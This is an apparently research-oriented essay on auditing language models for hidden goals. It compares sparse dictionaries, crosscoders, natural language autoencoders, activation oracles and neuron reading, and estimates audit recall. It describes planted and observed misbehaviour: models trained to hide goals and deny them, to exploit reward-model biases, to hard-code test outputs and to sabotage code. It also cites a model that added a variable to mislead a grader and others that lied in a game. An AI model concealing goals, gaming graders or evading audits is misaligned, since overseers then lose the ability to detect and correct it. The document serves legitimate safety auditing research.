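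Contrasting two groups of answers can also pick out latents for the subject matter of one group. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They ranked latents by the difference in average activation between cases where it made the trade and cases where it refused. The top latents included ones for quantity fields in structured data, financial trading transactions and code for executing trades. The researchers take this as a sign that the dictionary captures ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that these latents are active on any text about placing an order, lawful or not. A control group of lawful trades would separate the two explanations.

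### Ranking by difference from a reference model

Ranking latents by their rise since an earlier copy of the model needs no guess about which prompts to contrast. A crosscoder, trained on both models at once, offers another way to make the comparison. Each latent has one value $f_j$ on a token but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a latent's direction has shrunk to nothing in the earlier model, the concept is supposedly new. A common score for this, written here for a base model and the chat model made from it, is

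$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A crosscoder latent's relative decoder norm is 1 if only the chat model uses the latent, 0 if only the base model uses it, and 0.5 if its decoder directions in the two models are equally long. Researchers call latents above 0.9 "chat-only", and an auditor would naturally read those first.

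Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways a concept that both models share can get a score of 1. Both come from the standard sparsity penalty, which for latent $j$ is $f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$ on each token.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty's weight is 0.8. The penalty lowers each reconstruction by half that weight, or 0.4, which leaves 0.6 in the chat model and nothing in the base model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, even though the base model has it at 30% of the strength.

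In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the base and chat models. If the concept has strength 1 in both, a shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent add 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

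Their check, latent scaling, asks how much of the chat model's direction is present in the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. It finds the multiple $\beta$ that fits best over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the ratio of the base model's coefficient to the chat model's is near 0, the concept is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have the concept equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.3. Fitting to the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations detects shrinkage, and fitting to its reconstruction detects decoupling.

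Minder and colleagues tried this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them showed one of the two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the length of directions and keeps only the strongest latents in a batch, so splitting a shared concept takes up two places instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer apparent chat-only latents but more genuine ones, including latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. An auditor should therefore use BatchTopK, or run latent scaling on any crosscoder that someone else trained.

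Neither remedy helps with a goal that strengthens an existing concept. If fine-tuning raises a feature's strength from 1 to 1.5, its score is about 0.67, and an auditor who reads only the latents above 0.9 won't see it. The "toxic persona" would probably score in this range, because GPT-4o seems to have had it before the bad fine-tuning.

### Why automatic labels can mislead

A language model normally labels the latents in an auditor's ranked list, then scores each label by using it to predict where the latent is active. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of correct predictions as the score.

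A label can be wrong and still score well if the model that writes it sees only the latent's strongest examples. Suppose a latent for pleasing people is active on 1,000 passages. In the 20 strongest, the model being studied praises a student's essay, and in the other 980 it gives in to customers, officials and programmers. A labeling model that sees only those 20 will write a label like "feedback on student essays". If the active test passages also come from the top of the range, the label will get a nearly perfect score. Drawing both the examples and the test passages from the whole range would expose the mistake, but it may also leave the latent without any clear label. Smith and colleagues note that a latent's weak activations often don't look interpretable.

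They also point out that a dictionary's average label score can be misleading because it counts every latent equally, however often each is active. For example, a dictionary might have 990 latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 and score 0.95, and 10 latents that are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.6. The plain average is about 0.95, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.66. An auditor who ranks latents by activation on each token will mostly see the ten badly labelled ones, so the weighted average better reflects the labels they will read.

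A latent with a good label may still have little effect on the model. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries on three small models and compared their label scores with how well their latents worked for steering. A language model rated the steered answers for whether the concept appeared, whether the answer still followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs of dictionaries, the one with the better label score was also better for steering.

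They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. These latents steered much better, but among them the correlation between steering performance and label scores was about zero. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that any particular badly labelled latent matters, but it is still a good reason not to delete latents with low label scores. Audits could also use this selection rule to rank latents, since it requires no knowledge of the goal.

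### Searching the labels for "deception"

Searching the labels for worrying words can pick out latents that are inactive when the model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried this with a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies they examined, though one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and turning down the ones labelled for deception didn't stop the lying.

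The study's design is too weak to show that dictionaries lack a latent for deception. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so lying was close to following instructions. The study chose latents by keyword, had few trials for most models and didn't report how often the latents were active. Adjusting latents also did sometimes change whether the model lied. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery made the model lie where it otherwise didn't, and turning down three latents together occasionally prevented lying but made the answers much less coherent.

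The results fit with how labels are made. A label like "deception and betrayal" comes from passages that are probably *about* betrayal, such as novels and news reports. A model playing a role in a game may not represent its own false statement the same way.

### A test with 56 planted goals

AuditBench tested whether this process produces a finding. Sheshadri and colleagues had each model play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Besides the behaviours already mentioned, they planted others: subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, making up citations about AI safety, and hiding AI-welfare messages in data the model believes to be synthetic.

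Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which researchers had observed PRISM-4 doing it. The models often confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to, again in two ways. One method used only rewritten conversations with the confessions removed, and the other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, each with two kinds of planting and two kinds of concealment, make 56 models.

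The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

The most successful tools worked only with text. In text completion, the model continues a raw document outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of its answer. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs and returned all the results at once.

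| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not scaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The dictionary gave little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and weren't trained with KTO, the five tools that used the model's internals had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These tools were on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone on the KTO-trained models. The best tool was only 2.1 points better than chat on the KTO models that had learned from conversations.

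### One success and one failure

The dictionary did make a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary. The tool listed latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed that the model was biased against AI regulation in particular.

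That is a real example of bottom-up search working, but the result should be discounted somewhat. If the dictionary made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in about one comparison in 130, and there were 56 models in which one could occur. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, including the theme filter's threshold. Three other tools did better, finding the behaviour in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

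The agent failed on the hard-coding model, even though the model's latents for competitive-programming formats were on the list. That model behaves normally on competitive programming problems unless they are impossible, and the label doesn't suggest trying impossible ones, so the agent had to think of them itself. The "AI regulation" label was closer to the goal because it named the subject of the bias, and almost any question about that subject brings the bias out.

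### Why the evidence didn't become a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool that brings up good evidence may not help the agent that uses it.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When agents had prefilling, they often prefilled words the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helped because it used these tools for the agent.

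The dictionary tool has a related limitation. It takes no input and always returns the latents for the same 50 prompts. The agent could ask the model about legislation but couldn't see which latents were active while the model answered. AuditBench therefore tested a dictionary only as a list to read at the start. A fairer test would probably let the investigator apply the dictionary to its own prompts or use it for steering.

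Noisy tools also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat. In half of those runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models that had been steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agents. A list of latents could also distract agents, since it would contain many suspicious labels unrelated to the goal.

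The third reason is that an agent may have the right evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis, as with the hard-coding model.

Some of this may depend on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. They also mention a 2025 auditing game in which three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective. But even a stronger investigator would need a list that includes the relevant latents, and the 50 prompts probably left many of them out.

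### Reading a list

Reading the top of several rankings is safer than reading further down one, because rankings based on a contrast between prompts and rankings based on a comparison with an earlier model leave out different goals. The top 100 of three rankings contain at most 300 features, so reading them takes no more work than reading the top 300 of one.

If a language model filters the list, the auditor should keep the discarded latents and read a random sample of them. If 2% were relevant, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should be especially suspicious of instructions to reject latents about AI or the assistant's style, because many of the goals that worry auditors are about those things.

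For the latents that remain, the auditor should read passages from the suspect model's own transcripts, sampled across each latent's full range of activation, because the passages behind a published label usually come from other text. It also helps to read what the model wrote after the latent became active, since a goal shows up in what the model does next.

The hardest step is to get from a subject to a behaviour. One method is to take each label and write down what a model would do there if it cut corners, wanted approval, favoured somebody or had something to hide. For competitive programming, that gives four guesses:

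- copying the expected outputs into the code
- praising a bad solution
- recommending one company's tools
- leaving a flaw in the code

The auditor thought of these four motives in advance, so the method isn't purely bottom-up. But combining each motive with each of the 300 labels gives 1,200 hypotheses, far more than most people would write down unaided, and a language model can test them.

AuditBench's instructions to its investigator include a useful pattern for these tests, which is to change one thing at a time. Applied to the first guess, it might look like this:

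| Test | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Suspected trigger | A programming problem that has no solution, with test cases |
| Close neighbour | The same problem, changed so that it has a solution |
| Something else in the same category | A request to prove a false theorem |
| Neutral baseline | An ordinary question about code |

If the model fakes a solution only in the first case, the auditor has a narrow, credible finding. If it also fakes the proof, the auditor should widen the hypothesis to hiding failure in general.

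An auditor can also test the reading step separately by planting a goal in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in two ways to develop their tools. In one, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed towards it. In the other, a language model that didn't know the behaviour read all the output and made ten guesses. If the first model finds plenty of evidence and the second still guesses wrong, the auditor should work on how the list is read before training another dictionary.

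## Adding readings that do not use a sparse dictionary

Careful reading of a dictionary's latents can't recover a goal that has no latent. Other methods read a model's activations without a learned list of directions, and each can find some goals that a dictionary leaves out. But they all depend on the text the model processes, so, like a dictionary, they miss any goal that the text never activates.

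### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle stage is a short text instead of a list of latents. Anthropic researchers introduced it in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, an NLA has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ where a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$. Training lowers the average squared error:

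$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with training making a description more likely if it leads to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require readable text, so the two parts could develop a private code. Some early runs did drift into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages. To check for a code, they then paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

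An NLA appeals to auditors because it needs neither a list of concepts nor a question. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one transcript before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them there.

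Another case was closer to a hidden goal. A prompt told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in a program. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

### An audit without the training data

The most relevant test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had given the hidden aim of exploiting errors in reward models (the models that score answers during training). Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

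An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model had learned of its odd habits as documented reward-model biases, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

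Those other tools included a dictionary. The researchers trained the dictionary and the NLA on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford study. The dictionary had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. In an earlier, similar study, agents with a dictionary succeeded, but only if its training text included the invented documents. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, which AuditBench's agents had failed to do on the hard-coding model. They didn't significantly raise the number of habits the agents found.

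A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. If runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 72% to 80% of the time, but the auditor would have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones.

The NLA also had an advantage that a dictionary can't have, because it started as a copy of the misaligned model and its weights already contained the Oxford study. The verbaliser may have picked up chocolate from the activation vector and supplied the link to reward models from its own weights. That would still help an auditor by revealing something the model learned, but it wouldn't prove that the idea of a reward model was active when the model added the chocolate. A goal that arose by accident has no documents describing it, so a verbaliser might be much worse at putting it into words.

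The choice of layer helped too. The researchers read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that depth for their general evaluations of NLAs, so an auditor who copied their setting would have missed the root cause. An auditor who doesn't know the right layer has to train NLAs at several layers.

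### What an NLA description leaves out or makes up

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. False statements about the text are easy to catch, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to study when a description is reliable. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general subject rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred on several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

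A false statement about a model's motives is harder to catch because there is no text to check it against, but an auditor can test it by editing the description. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even ones, and the model almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activations at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector instead had a weaker effect. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, so the experiment demonstrates the technique well but is weak evidence about Claude's motives.

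NLAs may miss weak goals. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance, which is no better than many sparse dictionaries. Suppose the piece that a goal adds to an activation vector is a tenth as long as the vector and at right angles to the rest. Leaving it out adds only about 1% of the vector's squared length to the error, when 20% to 40% of the variance is already missing. Using some of the verbaliser's 500 tokens to describe the goal would then reduce the error only slightly, and using them to add detail about the subject could reduce it more.

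The verbaliser may also be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a planted trigger phrase, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They call the concern speculative and say it hasn't hindered their audits so far.

Compute limits how much an auditor can read. Training an NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. When the researchers measured how often Claude suspected a test, they sampled 50 random tokens from each response. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, this sampling detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, because the statement took up only a small part of a long answer.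 A random sample of 50 tokens would miss a goal active on 20 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation about 36% of the time.

Auditors can use the same measurements to check their own transcripts. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. If these signs appear in an audit's transcripts about as often as they did on the benchmark, the transcripts are a poor place to look for a goal that the model pursues only when it does not suspect a test.

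### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation vector and a question, such as what language the text is in or whether the model recognises a test, and writes an answer. Researchers train oracles on transcripts where they know the answer in advance. For example, if an instruction told an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the researchers know the right answer to a question about the assistant's choice of subject.

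Having to ask the oracle a question is a serious limitation when the goal is unknown, because the question has to contain the hypothesis. A general question, like "what is the assistant trying to achieve?", may not reveal the goal, because the oracle was trained to report properties that a prompt put into the activations, and a goal that comes from the model's weights may look different. It is also unclear how far any oracle generalises, since researchers can train it only on properties for which they have the answers.

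A question's wording can also lead an oracle toward a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple changes in wording raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. NLAs invent things too, but an NLA mentioning Russian unprompted is better evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian than an oracle answering yes when asked.

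Oracles are more useful once an auditor has a long list of guesses. Combining 300 latent labels with four possible motives gave 1,200 hypotheses, and an oracle could check each one on the relevant transcripts. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of them, the auditor would have 60 false leads. Asking each question in several wordings, and on transcripts where the answer should be no, would help remove some of these.

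A lens can be used without first choosing a question, but its output is limited to single words. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's output, averages this over many tokens, and uses the average to turn an activation vector into a list of words. Some tokens add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary finding in *Circuits Updates* that the lens improves when the activations are sorted into clusters and the clusters that give poor results are mostly discarded. In the example of a model that secretly campaigns for a party, a lens might list the party's name, but no single word would express the plan to persuade undecided users.

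### Reading the model's own neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a separate dictionary may be unnecessary. He looks at the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that read the activation vector and add something to it. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he treats the two signs as separate poles. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

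Earlier figures were far lower. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found at most 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and in *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. He attributes the increase to better tools and changes in how developers build models. He also thinks researchers misread the classic examples of neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings. For example, an image model's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape that both share. Other neurons look mixed because they came to respond to more things during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

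If Cammarata is right, several ways of missing a goal disappear. Neurons are part of the model, so their outputs add up exactly to what the MLP block contributes, with no reconstruction error. Nobody has to choose a training text, a width or an L0, so two auditors would start from the same list of neurons. No sparsity penalty encourages one unit to absorb another. A rare goal also wouldn't be left out for lack of a latent, because the neurons that carry it exist whether or not the auditor's text activates them.

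Other problems would remain. To label a neuron, an auditor still needs text that activates it, and then has to guess a behaviour from the label. Models also move information between tokens by attention, which has no neurons of this kind, so even a complete list of MLP neurons leaves out part of the model. A goal spread over hundreds of neurons is also as hard to spot as one spread over hundreds of latents.

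Labels have a similar weakness. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and steam engines. So a label based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead an auditor, just as a latent's label can.

One of his ideas could improve labels for goals. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes his newer view that a neuron acts like a gate, so it is better to ask what the neuron lets through than what it responds to. A preference is more like a gate than a topic, and an auditor who took this view would label a neuron by how the text changes after it becomes active. This takes more work, because the auditor has to switch the neuron off and compare the text.

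### Objections to the neuron claim

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and specialists were less impressed than many of its readers. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. This matters for an audit because, if one "job" can run from the letters "iy" to "do it yourself", someone who knows one end of the chain can't predict the other.

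*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the post offers little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure a jump in interpretability.

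The number of neurons active at once is a practical obstacle. Goodfire's later technical paper kept only the strongest neurons in each layer on each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the one model it tested, 7.8% of the neurons in the relevant parts were enough to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

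The absolute number of neurons matters most to an auditor. In a layer of 20,000 neurons, 21.5% is 4,300 neurons on every token, whereas most of the dictionaries described so far had between 20 and 320 active latents. The comparison is rough, because a dictionary's reconstruction also makes predictions worse. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and use them to trace the parts of a model behind its behaviour. The two results may be compatible, since a model could need thousands of neurons for its predictions overall but only a few for one behaviour. But an auditor has to know the behaviour first to pick out those few.

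### Explaining incidents or finding unknown goals

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it has moved away from that approach. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new basic research on how models think.

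One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their words is becoming a less reliable way to catch trouble. He gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites a similar report by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that Claude and other models have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and someone has to find out why.

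An investigation of that sort starts from a transcript in which the model did something wrong, so researchers can check what was active at that moment. An audit for unknown goals has no such starting point. The change in priorities is therefore weak evidence about whether dictionaries are good at finding goals that haven't yet shown up in the model's behavior.

Peng and colleagues argue that the poor record of sparse dictionaries on concepts named in advance is no reason to give up on them for discovery. But they made this argument in 2025, before NLAs, and compared dictionaries with methods that need a named concept. NLAs don't need one, and in the Haiku 3.5 audit they revealed a root cause that the dictionary didn't. This makes it harder to claim that dictionaries are the best tool for discovery. However, the audit covered only one game with one planted goal, which the model had read about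 at length.

A dictionary still has an advantage in scale. Its latents stay the same from one token to the next, so an auditor can count how often each is active over 10 million tokens and compare the counts between two models or two situations. To read the same tokens, an NLA would have to generate 5 billion tokens of description, and someone would then have to decide whether "wants to please the user" in one place and "seeks a good rating" in another are the same finding. A dictionary's encoder is also a simple calculation on the activations, so it is less able to add information that isn't there. These are good reasons to use a dictionary for broad searches and an NLA for close reading.

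### Which goals each method tends to miss

| Method | What the auditor has to supply | Goals it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Training text, a width and an L0 | Goals too rare to get a latent, and goals that training has split or absorbed |
| Natural language autoencoder | A layer and a selection of tokens | Weak goals beside a strong subject, and goals the verbaliser can't put into words |
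| Activation oracle | A question | Goals nobody thought to ask about |
| Jacobian lens | A layer | Goals that no single word names |
| MLP neurons | A way to choose among thousands of active neurons | Goals spread over many neurons or carried by attention |
| Average difference from an earlier copy | The earlier copy | Goals that both copies share, and goals active only in rare situations |
| Questioning the model without looking inside | Prompts | Goals the model hides, and goals with an unusual trigger |

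The methods in the table can compensate for one another if the auditor combines them in the right order. Running a dictionary on every transcript takes little compute, so the auditor can use it to choose which tokens to examine more closely. These would be tokens where a suspicious latent is active and tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly, which can also be used for a second dictionary on the error. The auditor should add the token at which the assistant's answer begins, where mentions of reward models were most frequent in the Haiku 3.5 audit, and some random tokens in case the dictionary misses the relevant ones.

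Running NLAs at two layers on 50 tokens from each of 200 transcripts produces about 10 million tokens of descriptions, which another language model can sort into recurring themes. An oracle can then check the themes on other transcripts, and tests of the model's behaviour determine which to keep.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. An NLA and an oracle may both start as copies of the suspect model, so they can have the same gaps as that model. If all the methods read the same layer, they will all miss a goal that forms in a later one. None of them is likely to reveal a goal that the model follows without representing it, like the chess program's habit with its queen. An NLA might describe the individual moves, but the auditor would still have to notice the pattern.

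Nobody seems to have compared these methods on models whose planted goals came only from examples of the behaviour. AuditBench's conversation-trained models would suit such a test, which would show whether NLAs can put a goal into words when the model wasn't trained on documents describing it.

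## Estimating what the search missed and stating the result

Combining these methods gives an auditor a list of confirmed goals, which may be empty. An empty list could mean that the model has no hidden goals or that the search was weak. To tell which, the auditor has to estimate recall (the share of the model's goals that the search finds), and can do so in several indirect ways. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come with a source.

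### Recall as a product of steps

Suppose the prompts evoke a goal with probability 0.8. If they do, the dictionary has a usable latent for it with probability 0.6. If it has one, the ranking puts that latent among those someone reads with probability 0.7, and the reader then recognises it as a sign of the goal with probability 0.5. Recall is the product:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.168$$

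The search misses five goals in six, even though no single step has a very low success rate. Widening the dictionary enough to raise its rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase recall to 25%. Improving the reading step from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase recall to 30% and would probably take less computing time.

A search can also lose a finding at the reporting step, when a person or program notices something but doesn't report it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes this step in a model of audits, but it assumes the reporting probabilities, from 0.6 to 1.0, rather than measuring them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, and a human auditor had to tell them apart from two benign versions. An automated agent tested the models in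 about 700 scenarios. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report because the evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts. The human auditor read the highest-scoring transcripts and identified all five models correctly within two hours. That audit examined behaviour, but a language model that summarises a long list of latents could lose evidence in the same way.

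Multiplying average rates can also give the wrong answer, because a goal's chance of passing one step may be related to its chance of passing another. Suppose two steps each succeed for half of all goals, so the product is 25%. If half the goals pass each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, recall is 41%. If the goals with probability 0.9 at one step have probability 0.1 at the other, recall is only 9%. This can happen with a goal that is always active, which easily gets a latent but cancels out in a contrast between prompts. The product is useful for finding the weakest step, but the auditor should measure recall by running the whole search.

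### What planted goals can show

The direct way to do this is to plant known goals in copies of the model and have someone who doesn't know them run the search. If the search misses a share $m$ of such goals, it finds all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 14 goals this is about 19%, so a method with a perfect score could still miss nearly one goal in five. The calculation is similar for the imperfect scores in the table.

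| Planted goals found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 63% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 7 of 10 | 61% |
| 14 of 14 | 19% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

The first three rows are real results from audits that relied largely on behaviour. Treutlein's auditor found 3 of 3. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated method identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions. It also describes four exercises with deliberately misaligned models, and the audit failed in one of them. Four results establish little, and these exercises differed a lot, so the 75% success rate is only a rough figure.

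Researchers had trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, even though the researchers hadn't trained the model to hide it or to avoid mentioning it elsewhere. Anthropic considers this consistent with its general claim that an audit may not detect behaviour that is rare or absent in the audit's inputs. A sparse dictionary would probably have missed it too, unless someone had run the model through such a series of sessions.

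An auditor should count planted goals rather than runs, because repeated runs on one behaviour provide little evidence about others. AuditBench has many runs but only 14 behaviours. Its developers used six of these to tune their tools, which leaves eight for an unbiased test. Even if an audit found all eight, the true miss rate could still be 31%.

The bound applies only to goals like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although the models had the same behaviours and differed only in training method. An auditor should therefore plant each goal in several ways and at several strengths.

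*CleanScore* (2026) does something similar for audits that check whether models score better on public benchmark questions. It planted advantages of known sizes in its data and counted how often the audit detected them. With 100 original questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. A similar table for planted goals would list recall for goals that appear in 50%, 5% and 1% of the training examples.

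### Recall and false alarms

A search can reach any recall if it proposes enough candidate goals. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which studies automated checks of code, therefore reports its auditor's 30% recall only together with its 16% false-positive rate. AuditBench's agents could make ten guesses, and they would presumably have succeeded more often with a hundred.

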